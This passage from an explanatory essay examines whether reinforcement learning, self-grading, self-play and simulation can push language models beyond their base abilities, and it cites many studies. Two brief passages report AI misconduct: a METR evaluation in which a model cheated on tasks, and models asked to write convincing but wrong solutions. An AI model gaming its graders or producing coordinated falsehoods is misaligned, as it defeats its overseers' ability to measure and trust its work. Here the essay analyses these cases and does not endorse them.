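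On this evidence, the common published forms of RLVR mainly make models of up to a few tens of billions of weights more reliable, but those models often lose some rare solutions. The base model isn't necessarily a ceiling, since Skywork-OR1, the trained search agent and the experiments on combining skills all suggest that training can extend a model's abilities somewhat. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 don't settle the question, because the developers haven't released the base models for comparison. A gain in reliability also doesn't prove that the reward carried much information about correctness, since rewards based on a model's own confidence can produce similar gains, as the next section describes.

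### Games with no instructions

The tests so far use familiar kinds of problems, but intelligence, as this dispute uses the word, includes performance on unfamiliar ones. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. At release, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on September 3.

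On the same day, the foundation also published a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, obtained with a different harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play stays available to it. The foundation's standard harness treats every company's model alike, so the foundation regards 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The higher score used context-management features that OpenAI had designed, which affect how a model keeps track of a long game. The weights were the same in both tests, so the difference of about 37 points came from the harness. A base model's pass@k likewise depends on its instructions and token limit as well as its weights.

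The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months counts against the idea that current training produces skill only on tasks that models have practised. It is weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning contributed, because the foundation tested finished models from different companies, not one model before and after reinforcement learning. The test games were not public, but their general format was, so developers could have trained later models on similar games.

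Even a score of 99.9% would not show ability beyond the human level. The foundation chose games that people can solve and measures a system's play against theirs, so the top of the scale is roughly human performance. A system slightly better than people and one far better would both score close to 100%. Showing that a model has surpassed people requires tasks at which people have failed or can be beaten, such as unsolved mathematical problems or a match at Go.

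## Models that are graded by models

Most of what people ask of a language model has no answer key. No program can decide whether a summary is clear or legal advice is sound, so developers who train on such tasks usually get the score from another model. Often this is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a network to give each answer a number r that fits those choices through the formula

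$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the network predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. The developers then use this score as the reward. They can also have a separate language model grade the answers, or have the model in training grade its own.

A model that grades answers makes mistakes, unlike the rules of Go, and training can favour an answer because of those mistakes. A reward model inherits its raters' inability to tell some answers apart, which can leave errors that more ratings do not remove, and it also makes mistakes of its own. An imperfect judge can still be useful if it is better at checking answers than the model being trained is at producing them.

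### When checking beats answering

Suppose the equation solver gets a hard equation right in 40% of its attempts. When it checks its own answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts it accepts 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so two thirds of the accepted answers are right. In general, the share of right answers rises from p to

$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

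where a is the share of right answers that the checker accepts and b is the share of wrong ones. The check multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b, which is 3 here, so they go from 2:3 to 2:1. What counts is this ratio. A checker that accepts everything is 90% accurate when the model is right 90% of the time, but it adds nothing.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the improvement the generation-verification gap:

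$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

J(f) is the average score of the model f, and the other term is its average score after the verdicts of a checker g are used to reweight its answers to each question. In the example, the gap is 27 percentage points. Training the model on the accepted answers can give it most of that gain if it learns to reproduce them faithfully.

The solver's answers to each question also have to vary. Suppose it always gets the same 40 of 100 equations right and the other 60 wrong. Two thirds of the accepted answers would still be right, but the solver would learn nothing from training on them, because the checker would never have two different answers to the same equation to choose between.

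Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each of several thousand mathematics problems and score those answers, then measured how much accuracy rose after discarding the answers that scored poorly. For the weakest models, including Qwen models with half a billion weights and Llama-2 7B, the gain was zero or negative with nearly every scoring method, although these models could solve some of the problems. Among stronger models, the gain as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with pretraining compute, at least when the model reasoned in writing before it gave a score. The gain was larger when a better model did the checking and smaller when a better model wrote the answers, probably because a good model's mistakes are harder to spot. Most models could not improve themselves on factual questions, or on reasoning problems beyond their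 ability.

The result for facts may depend on who proposes the answers. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models with 3 to 14 billion weights a set of invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could recall it, and when they later trained on unrelated facts, recall faded first. In these tests, the researchers supplied the candidate answers. A model that checks its own work has to catch mistakes that it already rates as plausible.

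### Asking the same checker again

After training on the accepted answers, the solver is right two thirds of the time. Its developers could repeat the process with the same checker, and the gain would depend on whether the checker makes new mistakes each time or repeats the same ones.

| Rounds of checking and training | Right answers if mistakes are fresh | Right answers if mistakes repeat |
|---|---|---|
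| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 86% | 67% |
| 3 | 95% | 67% |

If the checker makes new mistakes each round, the odds of a correct answer triple with every round. But if it repeats its mistakes, the only wrong answers left after the first round are ones it always accepts. The checker then accepts everything the solver writes, so the gap is zero and further rounds change nothing. Checking each answer three times within one round has the same effect as three rounds, removing random errors but leaving systematic ones.

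Davidson and colleagues found a clear systematic error. After their models had learned a fact, the researchers replaced its answer throughout the training sentences and trained the models further. When asked for the fact, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to check an answer, they still confirmed the old one as well as the new one. Asking such a model to check again would not distinguish the two answers.

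When Song and colleagues repeated the loop, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, and it fell at least as fast in larger models. That looks more like the right-hand column of the table than the middle one. The models' answers also became less varied, which would close the gap even with a good checker, because there would be fewer different answers to choose from.

### Sharpening

In 2024 Audrey Huang and colleagues named this kind of self-improvement "sharpening" and developed a theory of it. By the data processing inequality, a model that grades itself cannot gain new facts about the world, but it can shift probability towards answers it already rates highly. In the simplest version, an answer's score is the probability the model gives to the whole answer, and training aims to make the model give its most probable answer on the first attempt. Without this training, finding that answer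 might take hundreds of attempts and comparisons. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly learned from its own search, though game results also kept correcting it.

According to the theory, the less often the model already produces the best answer, the more attempts filtering needs to find it. In practice, filtering will never find an answer that appears once in a billion attempts. Huang and colleagues prove that a method that actively explores can sometimes avoid needing so many attempts.

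Sharpening makes a model less accurate when its most common answer is wrong. Some developers reward the answer that most of a model's attempts give. Suppose the solver tries 3x + 7 = 22 eight times, and five attempts give the wrong answer, 4, while three give the right answer, 5. Majority voting then rewards the five wrong attempts, and under GRPO each correct attempt gets an advantage of −1.29. Training makes the right answer rarer, so the wrong answer will probably win the next vote by a larger margin.

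### Improvement as a search for coherence

A model can also judge an answer by how well it fits the model's answers to other questions. Suppose it is asked what the capital of Australia is and where the country's parliament sits, and gives the four pairs of answers these probabilities.

| | Parliament in Canberra | Parliament in Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Capital is Canberra | 40% | 5% |
| Capital is Sydney | 33% | 22% |

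If someone asks only about the capital, Sydney is the more likely answer, by 55% to 45%. But the most likely pair of answers is Canberra for both questions, so choosing the answers together corrects the mistake without outside help.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, use this idea to explain why several methods that have no feedback can raise accuracy. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

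$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid q_n,\ \text{earlier questions and answers})$$

which is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. It is −1.32 for the pair with Canberra twice and −1.60 for the pair with Sydney as the capital and the parliament in Canberra. To search for a coherent set, a program repeatedly removes one answer and has the model answer that question again with all the other answers in view. Qiu and colleagues show that debate is a special case, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides and each revises its argument in reply to the other.

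The useful information comes from pretraining, which taught the model which answers tend to go together. Coherence acts as a preference for sets of answers that the model can describe in few bits. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a learner that balances this preference against accuracy on labelled examples. If the correct set of answers takes 100 bits to describe under the model, 10,000 labelled examples guarantee about 80% accuracy, with 99% confidence. With no labelled examples, the formula gives no guarantee. They link the theorem to training without labels through a conjecture, which they acknowledge they have not proved. They also warn that the method with the highest guaranteed minimum accuracy may not perform best in practice.

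On this account, the search should fail when pretraining has made a false set of answers more probable than the true one. If the model above gave 45% to Sydney for both questions, the search would settle on Sydney. It should also struggle with a large number of questions from a niche that pretraining barely covered, because it would have little true information to build on. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining already makes most consistent falsehoods improbable. This argument is reasonable for well-documented subjects but much weaker for disputed or new ones.

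The main experiment used a Llama model with one billion weights and 100 school word problems at a time. After 40 rounds of searching, the model's average accuracy had risen from 24.9% to 35.6%. Each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round required knowing the answers. On new questions, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The model's developer reports 44.4% on the same benchmark with different prompts, so the search may mostly have recovered an ability that the experiment's prompts failed to bring out.

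Coherence may be more useful for detecting bad answers. The researchers asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and for wrong but convincing ones, then had a model with 0.6 billion weights judge both. When it judged solutions separately, it gave the misleading ones higher probabilities, but a measure of how well solutions to related problems fitted together favoured the honest ones. So comparing many answers can help a weak judge identify honest ones when judging each answer separately does not. However, GPT-5 wrote these deceptions on request, and a model trained to score well on this measure might learn to write falsehoods that agree with one another.

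### Closed loops against true labels

The term "self-improvement" often covers loops that get outside help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the loop repeats and runs without continuing human supervision, and it allows separate teachers and verifiers. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) removed all such help in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They gave each model puzzles without answers, and the model had to solve them and judge its own solutions.

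In each puzzle, every person in a group either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which are which. There are 4 possible combinations with two people and 256 with eight. The researchers trained the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. For each training puzzle, a model wrote eight solutions and judged each one 16 times. The researchers kept the solutions on which its verdicts mostly agreed, and trained the model to prefer those it had accepted to those it had rejected. In a variant, the model also criticised and revised its solutions, and the researchers trained it on the cases where a revision turned a rejected solution into an accepted one. For comparison, they repeated the basic procedure using the true answers, instead of the model's verdicts, to grade the solutions.

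| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revisions | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

Training on its own judgement gave the largest Gemma model 87% of the benefit of training on true answers, compared with 16% for the Qwen model. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. The Gemma figures slightly overstate the benefit of self-grading, because they come from the best of four settings for how much agreement to require. At three of the four settings, the smallest model ended up worse than it started, and identifying the best setting required the true answers.

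Qi and colleagues report a remaining gap of 8 to 13 points for the four-billion-weight model, but they compare it with a model trained in two stages with true answers. After a single round, the gap was about 4 to 6 points. More rounds of self-grading did not close it. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 43.3% and then 44.1%, whereas one round of self-grading followed by one with true answers reached 53.2%.

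The loop did help on puzzles larger than any in training. On puzzles with six to eight people, the four-billion-weight model's score rose from 10.3% to about 20% after further rounds. But this doesn't show that it could solve puzzles it had never solved before, because with 32 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 78.0% before training and 78.8% after three rounds. Sharpening predicts this small change, although most of the studies in the previous section found similar results when the reward came from an answer key.

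The researchers also tested the checkers on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions. The smallest Gemma model accepted 32% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so it could barely tell them apart. The four-billion-weight model accepted 52% of the right ones and 42% of the wrong ones at first, then 62% and 18% after one round of training. Its checking had improved along with its solving, so a model's ability to grade itself can improve with training. If those new acceptance rates had held for its remaining solutions, the formula above implies that its score on the small puzzles would have risen from 71% to about 89% in the next round. It reached 74%. The sample is small and training never copies a filter perfectly, but the shortfall suggests that the model could not detect many of its remaining mistakes.

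The checker's prompt also affected its accuracy. A Gemma model with 27 billion weights judged these puzzles correctly 68% of the time with a prompt written specially for them and 90% with a general one. A small measured gap may therefore partly reflect a bad prompt. The closed loop helped less on ordinary mathematics, raising the four-billion-weight model's MATH500 score from 75.8% to 77.4%. Many of the mathematics training prompts asked for proofs or explanations, where a flawed argument can look convincing.

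Recognising an error is also different from repairing it. In one round of revision, the four-billion-weight model changed 27 of 100 solutions from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights their own faulty working and the correct answer. Each model wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, then used it to retry the question. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average. This may overstate the value of the hints, because the models retried only questions they had got wrong, so their scores could not fall. Gains tended to be smaller when hints were longer.

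*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) offers a different explanation for why such loops stall. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equal or better ones. The paper hypothesizes that lasting self-improvement has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can use an adequate description of its own workings. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without such a description, which suggests that improvement in general doesn't require one. It had a reliable external judge instead, and the paper notes that today's most advanced self-improving systems still depend on outside benchmarks.

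### Gains from random rewards

A model may learn nothing from the reward even when its score rises. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose by about 21 points. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by about 24 points, and rewarding right ones by about 29.

Random rewards favour good and bad attempts equally, so their effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues traced the gain to GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round. The limit restricts improbable tokens most, so random rewards on balance strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to work through problems by writing code, without running it, and its answers are more often right when they include code. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. With the limit's effect removed,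 random rewards no longer brought a reliable gain. Llama and OLMo models, which don't tend to work through problems in code this way, improved little or got worse.

Memorisation may also have contributed. Mingqi Wu and colleagues found later in 2025 that Qwen2.5 models could often reproduce the rest of a MATH500 problem from its opening part, which suggests that the problems were in their pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement.

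For this one model, a random reward produced nearly three quarters of the gain that true answers did. A study that reports a similar gain from a model's own confidence or from majority voting therefore has to show that a random reward would not have done as well, preferably on several families of models. The choice of reward still matters, because the closed-loop study found a difference between true answers and self-grading under the same procedure, and that difference can't come from a habit that any training would strengthen.

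*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewarded small models for answers whose tokens a separate model rated as probable. Two other language models then compared the trained model's answers with the original Qwen model's, and preferred the trained model's 59% to 70% of the time, depending on which model had supplied the reward. As a control, the paper also used a scoring network with random weights, and the trained model still won 55.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. For the scoring models that produced the largest gains, most of the improvement therefore came from what those models knew, and more capable scoring models generally helped more.

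Using a different model as the scorer avoids some shared mistakes, but the reward is then highest for text to which the scorer assigns high probability. A correct argument that the scorer rates as improbable gets a low reward, so Silver and Sutton's objection to expert ratings applies here too. Such training can bring a weak model closer to a stronger one, as distillation does, but it gives little reason to expect the trained model to surpass the scorer.

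### Pushing a learned score too far

Training can also raise a fallible score so far that it stops being a guide to quality, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. The standard measurement dates from 2022, when Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI used a reward model with six billion weights in place of human raters, so that they could look up the "true" score of any answer. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimised a language model to score highly on these. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

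When they optimised by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the change in the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would write. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here only as an illustration, it gives the following values.

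| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Change in true score |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | +0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | +1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | +0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. It falls because the search eventually finds answers whose high scores come from the judge's errors. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the peak higher and moved it to a larger d.

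The curve describes a fixed judge, so it doesn't set a permanent limit. Developers can collect new ratings on the model's latest answers, retrain the judge and continue. They can also stop early, but they need a measure of quality other than the judge's score to know when. Qiu and colleagues also recommend stopping early to keep the text coherent, because after many rounds it sometimes became unnatural while still scoring well on automatic benchmarks.

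Scores from automatic tests can also be a poor measure of a model's ability. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

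This was a test of a finished model, so it doesn't show which training rewards led to the cheating or produce a curve like Gao's. It does show that if a model were trained on the same tasks with an unguarded scorer, every successful cheat would earn the full reward. Training would then make cheating more common whether or not the model got better at the work.

### Training on a model's own text

When each model in a chain trains on the previous one's output, ability can be lost even with no score to exploit. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of the original text, and the first model learns the text's word frequencies perfectly. If that model writes 1,000 words, there is a 37% chance that the word is missing from them. A second model trained only on output without the word gives it a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can recover it. Common words survive longer,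 but over many generations the text becomes less varied.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this process in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a new copy of the starting model on its output, and kept repeating the second step. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits of different colours. At first the models mainly lost information about rare events, so a test on typical text could miss the start of the collapse.

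The experiment replaced the training text in every generation. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original text each time, performance declined only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) worked out the difference for a simple case, linear regression. If each generation trains only on the last one's output, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is 100 times what it was after one. If each generation's output joins all the earlier data, new noise enters with a smaller and smaller share, and the error stays below

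$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{16}+\dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times its first value, however long the chain.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, describe collapse as a danger even when generated text is only a tiny share of the data. They cite a 2024 result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, who use "collapse" for a weaker effect. In that analysis, a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, but the model need not get worse from one generation to the next.

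Filtering also changes the result, because the next model no longer trains on a random sample of the last one's output. If the equation solver is right 40% of the time, the program that checks its answers can keep only the right ones, which makes the training set more accurate than the solver. Even if the solver checked its own answers, the share of right ones would rise to two thirds. AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games and did not collapse, because the rules of Go and the search kept correcting it.

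A filter can also speed up the loss of variety if it prefers typical answers, as majority voting does. It only selects from what the model writes, so it cannot bring back words or methods that the model no longer produces. Original text and new observations can reintroduce them.

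## Where harder problems come from

Once a model solves every problem in its training set, even perfectly accurate feedback on those problems cannot improve it further. In a 2023 forum discussion of self-improving AI, two participants disagreed about what would happen then. One, a sceptic about runaway improvement, imagined a large set of automatically scored tasks, from answering questions to playing Minecraft, on which even the best people would fall short of full marks. The sceptic expected a system trained on these tasks to improve until it had solved them all. It would then be a "low superintelligence", more capable than people but not vastly so, because people with limited understanding wrote the tasks and the scoring programs.

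The other participant replied that AI researchers already get around this obstacle by adding harder tasks, and that a system able to do their job could do the same, much as people invent mathematics problems to challenge themselves. The sceptic denied that the system could do this. The other participant answered that the system would then not be superhuman yet, since people could still make progress that it could not.

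People can write tasks far beyond their own ability, contrary to the sceptic's assumption, as the example of factoring the product of two huge primes showed. Hard problems are therefore easy to create, but a model learns nothing from problems that it always fails or always solves. Training needs problems that are slightly beyond the model's current ability and whose solutions also help with other tasks.

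The reply also has a gap, because it assumes a system that can already do a researcher's whole job, including deciding which problems are worth adding. Training might instead produce a system that is excellent at solving the problems it is given but bad at choosing new ones.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

The sceptic also argued that some knowledge, such as how people's immune systems would respond to a new virus, is not in any existing data, so a system would need laboratories as well as intelligence. François Chollet, the AI researcher who later devised the ARC puzzles, had argued more broadly in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence always depends on a particular body, upbringing and set of problems. Children who grow up in the wild never fully acquire language, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no books and few intellectual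 challenges. Chollet concluded that our surroundings, not our brains, currently limit human intelligence. He compared improving only an AI's "brain" to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He pointed out that most of the possible worlds in that average have no patterns at all, while ours has many. One of his examples is a biased coin. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips instead. After M heads and N tails, it predicts heads with probability

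$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

The rule first puts the chance of heads at 50%, and after nine heads in twelve flips it gives 71%. It soon does almost as well as the specialised program on that program's own coin, and it works for every other coin too. But if the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule settles near one third, while a person notices the pattern and predicts each flip. Learners can therefore be more or less general in the world we live in, and a general learner need not be much less accurate than a specialised one on the specialised one's own task.

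Yudkowsky accepts that every learner needs some experience, but he objects that Chollet gives no argument that it needs so much that it slows everything down. People built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it in three days. He adds that human civilisation also taught itself, since there were no aliens to learn from. The children raised in the wild show only that evolution relied on children having other people around, as they normally did.

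This is a good answer to the idea that human surroundings fix a maximum for all minds. Chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and that did not stop people from becoming far more capable. But AlphaGo Zero had a perfect copy of its world, because the rules of Go define that world completely, and computers could play millions of games quickly. As people built civilisation, they taught themselves using feedback from the physical world, such as when a crop failed or a bridge fell down. How much experience a skill needs, and how quickly a system can get it, may therefore differ greatly between skills.

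### Models that set their own problems

AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength, because it played against itself. Researchers have looked for something similar for language models. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a single model both propose problems and solve them. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input for it. A Python interpreter runs the program, rejects it if it crashes or gives inconsistent results, and records the output. The model then tries to solve one of three puzzles:

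- find the output, given the program and the input
- find an input that produces the output, given the program
- write the program, given examples of inputs and outputs

The interpreter checks the answer by running code, so the scoring is accurate even if the proposer could not have solved its own puzzle.

The proposer also earns a reward, which keeps the puzzles at a useful level of difficulty. If the solver succeeds in a share p of several attempts, the proposer receives

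$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \\ 1-p & \text{if } p > 0 \end{cases}$$

*R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, uses two copies of a model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. It has no interpreter to check answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The challenger's basic reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the solver's attempts that gave that answer. The challenger loses some of this reward when its questions resemble one another. For eight attempts, the two rules give these rewards.

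| Attempts counted as right | *Absolute Zero* | *R-Zero* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

As the solver improves, it succeeds more often on familiar kinds of problem, and these earn the question-writer less. The writer then has to find harder ones to keep its reward, so the difficulty rises without anyone setting it. (The most common answer always matches at least one attempt, namely itself, which is why the top row cannot occur in *R-Zero*.)

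Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights that was already specialised in programming. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although all its training problems were about programs. Across both subjects, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. A Llama model gained much less. Since random rewards can also raise a Qwen model's mathematics score, part of the mathematics gain may come from behaviour the model already had.

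*R-Zero* raised a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model's mathematics scores by about 6.5 points in three rounds. Over the same rounds, the share of questions on which the most common answer was right fell from 79% to 63%. The answer key got worse as the questions got harder, which is the self-grading problem described in the previous section. In a follow-up paper, *R-Few*, several of the same researchers wrote that unguided loops of this kind often stop improving early or get worse. They showed the challenger a few human-written examples to keep its questions varied and sensible. This brought an eight-billion-weight model's mathematics score about 3 points above what *R-Zero* achieved.

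When an exact checker judges the answers, harder problems do not make the grading less reliable. Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma (2025) trained a system called STP, in which one part invents mathematical conjectures, another tries to prove them, and Lean checks the proofs. The inventing part learns from conjectures that the prover can barely prove. According to Yang and colleagues, it also has to pass a check on how the proofs use existing lemmas, the smaller results on which a proof builds. STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection. The best earlier result, 13.2%, came from repeatedly training a prover on its own successful proofs of a fixed set of statements. That method stalls when most of the remaining statements are too hard for the prover, while STP can invent easier conjectures as steps towards them.

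A model can also write a whole family of problems at once. *ReSyn* (2026) has a language model create environments, each with a program that generates puzzles and another that checks solutions. For a timetabling puzzle, the generator might take the numbers of rooms, teachers and clashes as settings, and the checker would only need to look for broken rules, so the model could set puzzles that it cannot yet solve. A seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model trained on such environments improved by a relative 27% on BBEH, a difficult set of reasoning tests. An improvement of that size would raise a score of 10% to 12.7%. Training on more kinds of environment produced a larger gain.

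None of these rules measures whether a problem is worth solving. A proposer could keep the solver's success rate near one half by posing ever longer sums or deliberately confusing programs. Yang and colleagues warn that generated tasks can be invalid or badly matched to the model's level, and that self-play can keep producing the same narrow range of experience. Difficulty alone is a poor guide to how much a model can learn, as the experiments with rows of cells showed for rule 30.

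### What people still supply

Yang and colleagues propose a five-level scale for how independent these systems are of people. It classifies the parts of a training loop by what people have to keep supplying. The examples in the last column come from this and earlier sections.

| Level | What people supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | an answer, test or judgement for every task | RLVR with an answer key |
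| L1 | standards that a reusable judge then applies | a reward model trained on ratings |
| L2 | most of the tasks and environments, but not the scores | rewarding the most common answer |
| L3 | broad goals, limits and a starting point | *Absolute Zero* |
| L4 | intentions, safety limits and independent checks | none yet |

RLVR with an answer key is on the lowest level, even though a program does the marking, because every new problem needs a new answer in the key. A single system can also use more than one level. Ordinary training on human preferences uses L0 when people compare answers and L1 when a reward model applies what it has learned from those comparisons.

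At L3, people still make many of the important choices. Zhao and colleagues chose a Python interpreter as the judge, picked the three types of puzzle, wrote the reward rule and began with a model pretrained on human text. The proposer invented problems within that framework, so it could not switch to chemistry, for example. L4 is an ideal in which the model, its judge, its tasks and its environments all improve together. Yang and colleagues warn that these parts could adapt to one another while performance by any outside standard stagnates or falls.

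A developer can remove people from more of the training process without making the resulting model more capable. AlphaGo Zero played only Go, a game whose rules people had written, and it surpassed every human player. The models in *R-Zero* write their own questions and answers, but they remained far below the best human mathematicians.

### Skills that only the world can test

Programs and proofs suit these loops because a computer can run or check them. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that practising most skills, by contrast, means acting in the world and seeing what happens. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed expects that if AI systems in a closed data centre improved one another against tests, they would get better at the tests without becoming generally superintelligent.

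Reed begins by pointing out that developers extend models' abilities today by building one practice environment after another. Mechanize, a company that makes these environments, describes each as a week's work by one engineer to fix one observed failure. Reed argues that developers wouldn't need so many if training on a few subjects improved everything else, and he concludes that models become good at what they practise.

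Reed then argues that the material for practising most tasks does not exist. A code repository contains a programmer's work itself, but text about other jobs usually describes the work from outside. Predicting every word of a president's biography would not teach a model to win an election. He compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He also gives the example of Claude, which writes persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but, in his experience, is not very good at playing it. Learning more from each example would not help when there are no examples of the work itself.

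Reed argues that simulations would not fill the gap either, because the systems could not tell whether a simulation was right. He notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems. Markets are harder still, because nobody can look up how many people will want a product that does not yet exist. That information, he argues, exists only once people choose whether to buy it.

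Reed expects superintelligence to come through a slow and expensive process of putting AI systems to work throughout the economy and learning from the results. For AI systems in general, his argument is therefore about how fast they improve. It implies a permanent limit only for systems cut off from the world, which would never learn certain skills through training.

The mathematical results of late 2026 do not count against Reed's argument, because Reed already makes an exception for tasks that consist of text. But "no data" is an exaggeration for many other tasks. Court transcripts, minutes of negotiations and company accounts record what people did and how it turned out, though with large gaps. Like Brahe's journal, they contain information that did not depend on the writer's understanding. The argument about markets applies equally to people. An entrepreneur cannot look up the demand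 for a new product, and has to guess, try and adjust. The argument shows that an AI system would have to run experiments too, but gives no reason why the system could not guess better or learn more from each trial than a person does.

### How far simulation goes

Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which new drone would most help Ukraine's army, but a simulator can supply most of the data for teaching a drone to fly. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich used reinforcement learning to train a racing drone called Swift through a vast amount of simulated practice. The simulator alone was not accurate enough, so the researchers recorded a small amount of data from real flights, measured how the drone's movements and camera-based estimates of its position differed from the simulated ones, and built those differences into the training. Swift then won 15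 of 25 races against three human champions on a real course.

Other people are harder to simulate than air. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, and a computer can simulate its rules exactly. Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta (2021) trained a program called DORA, without human data, to play a form of the game that allows no talking. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, it learned a style through self-play that was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games, so the researchers concluded that self-play alone might never produce superhuman results in the full game. Unlike a strong move in Go, which is strong against any opponent, a move in Diplomacy that depends on an ally's support fails if the other player does not understand it as an offer.

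A year later, Bakhtin and colleagues combined self-play with data from human games, adding a penalty for straying too far from how people play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of the new program had higher average scores than all other players with more than two games. This supports Reed's claim that a simulator cannot derive other people's habits from the rules, but counts against his further claim that simulation is therefore a dead end, since records of past games supplied the missing information and much of the program's remaining skill came from simulated practice.

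Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed reject simulated experience more firmly, calling synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world. They have a stake in the answer, because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. But Swift and the Diplomacy programs suggest that a simulator only has to be accurate about the things that affect the task, though it takes real data to discover what those are.

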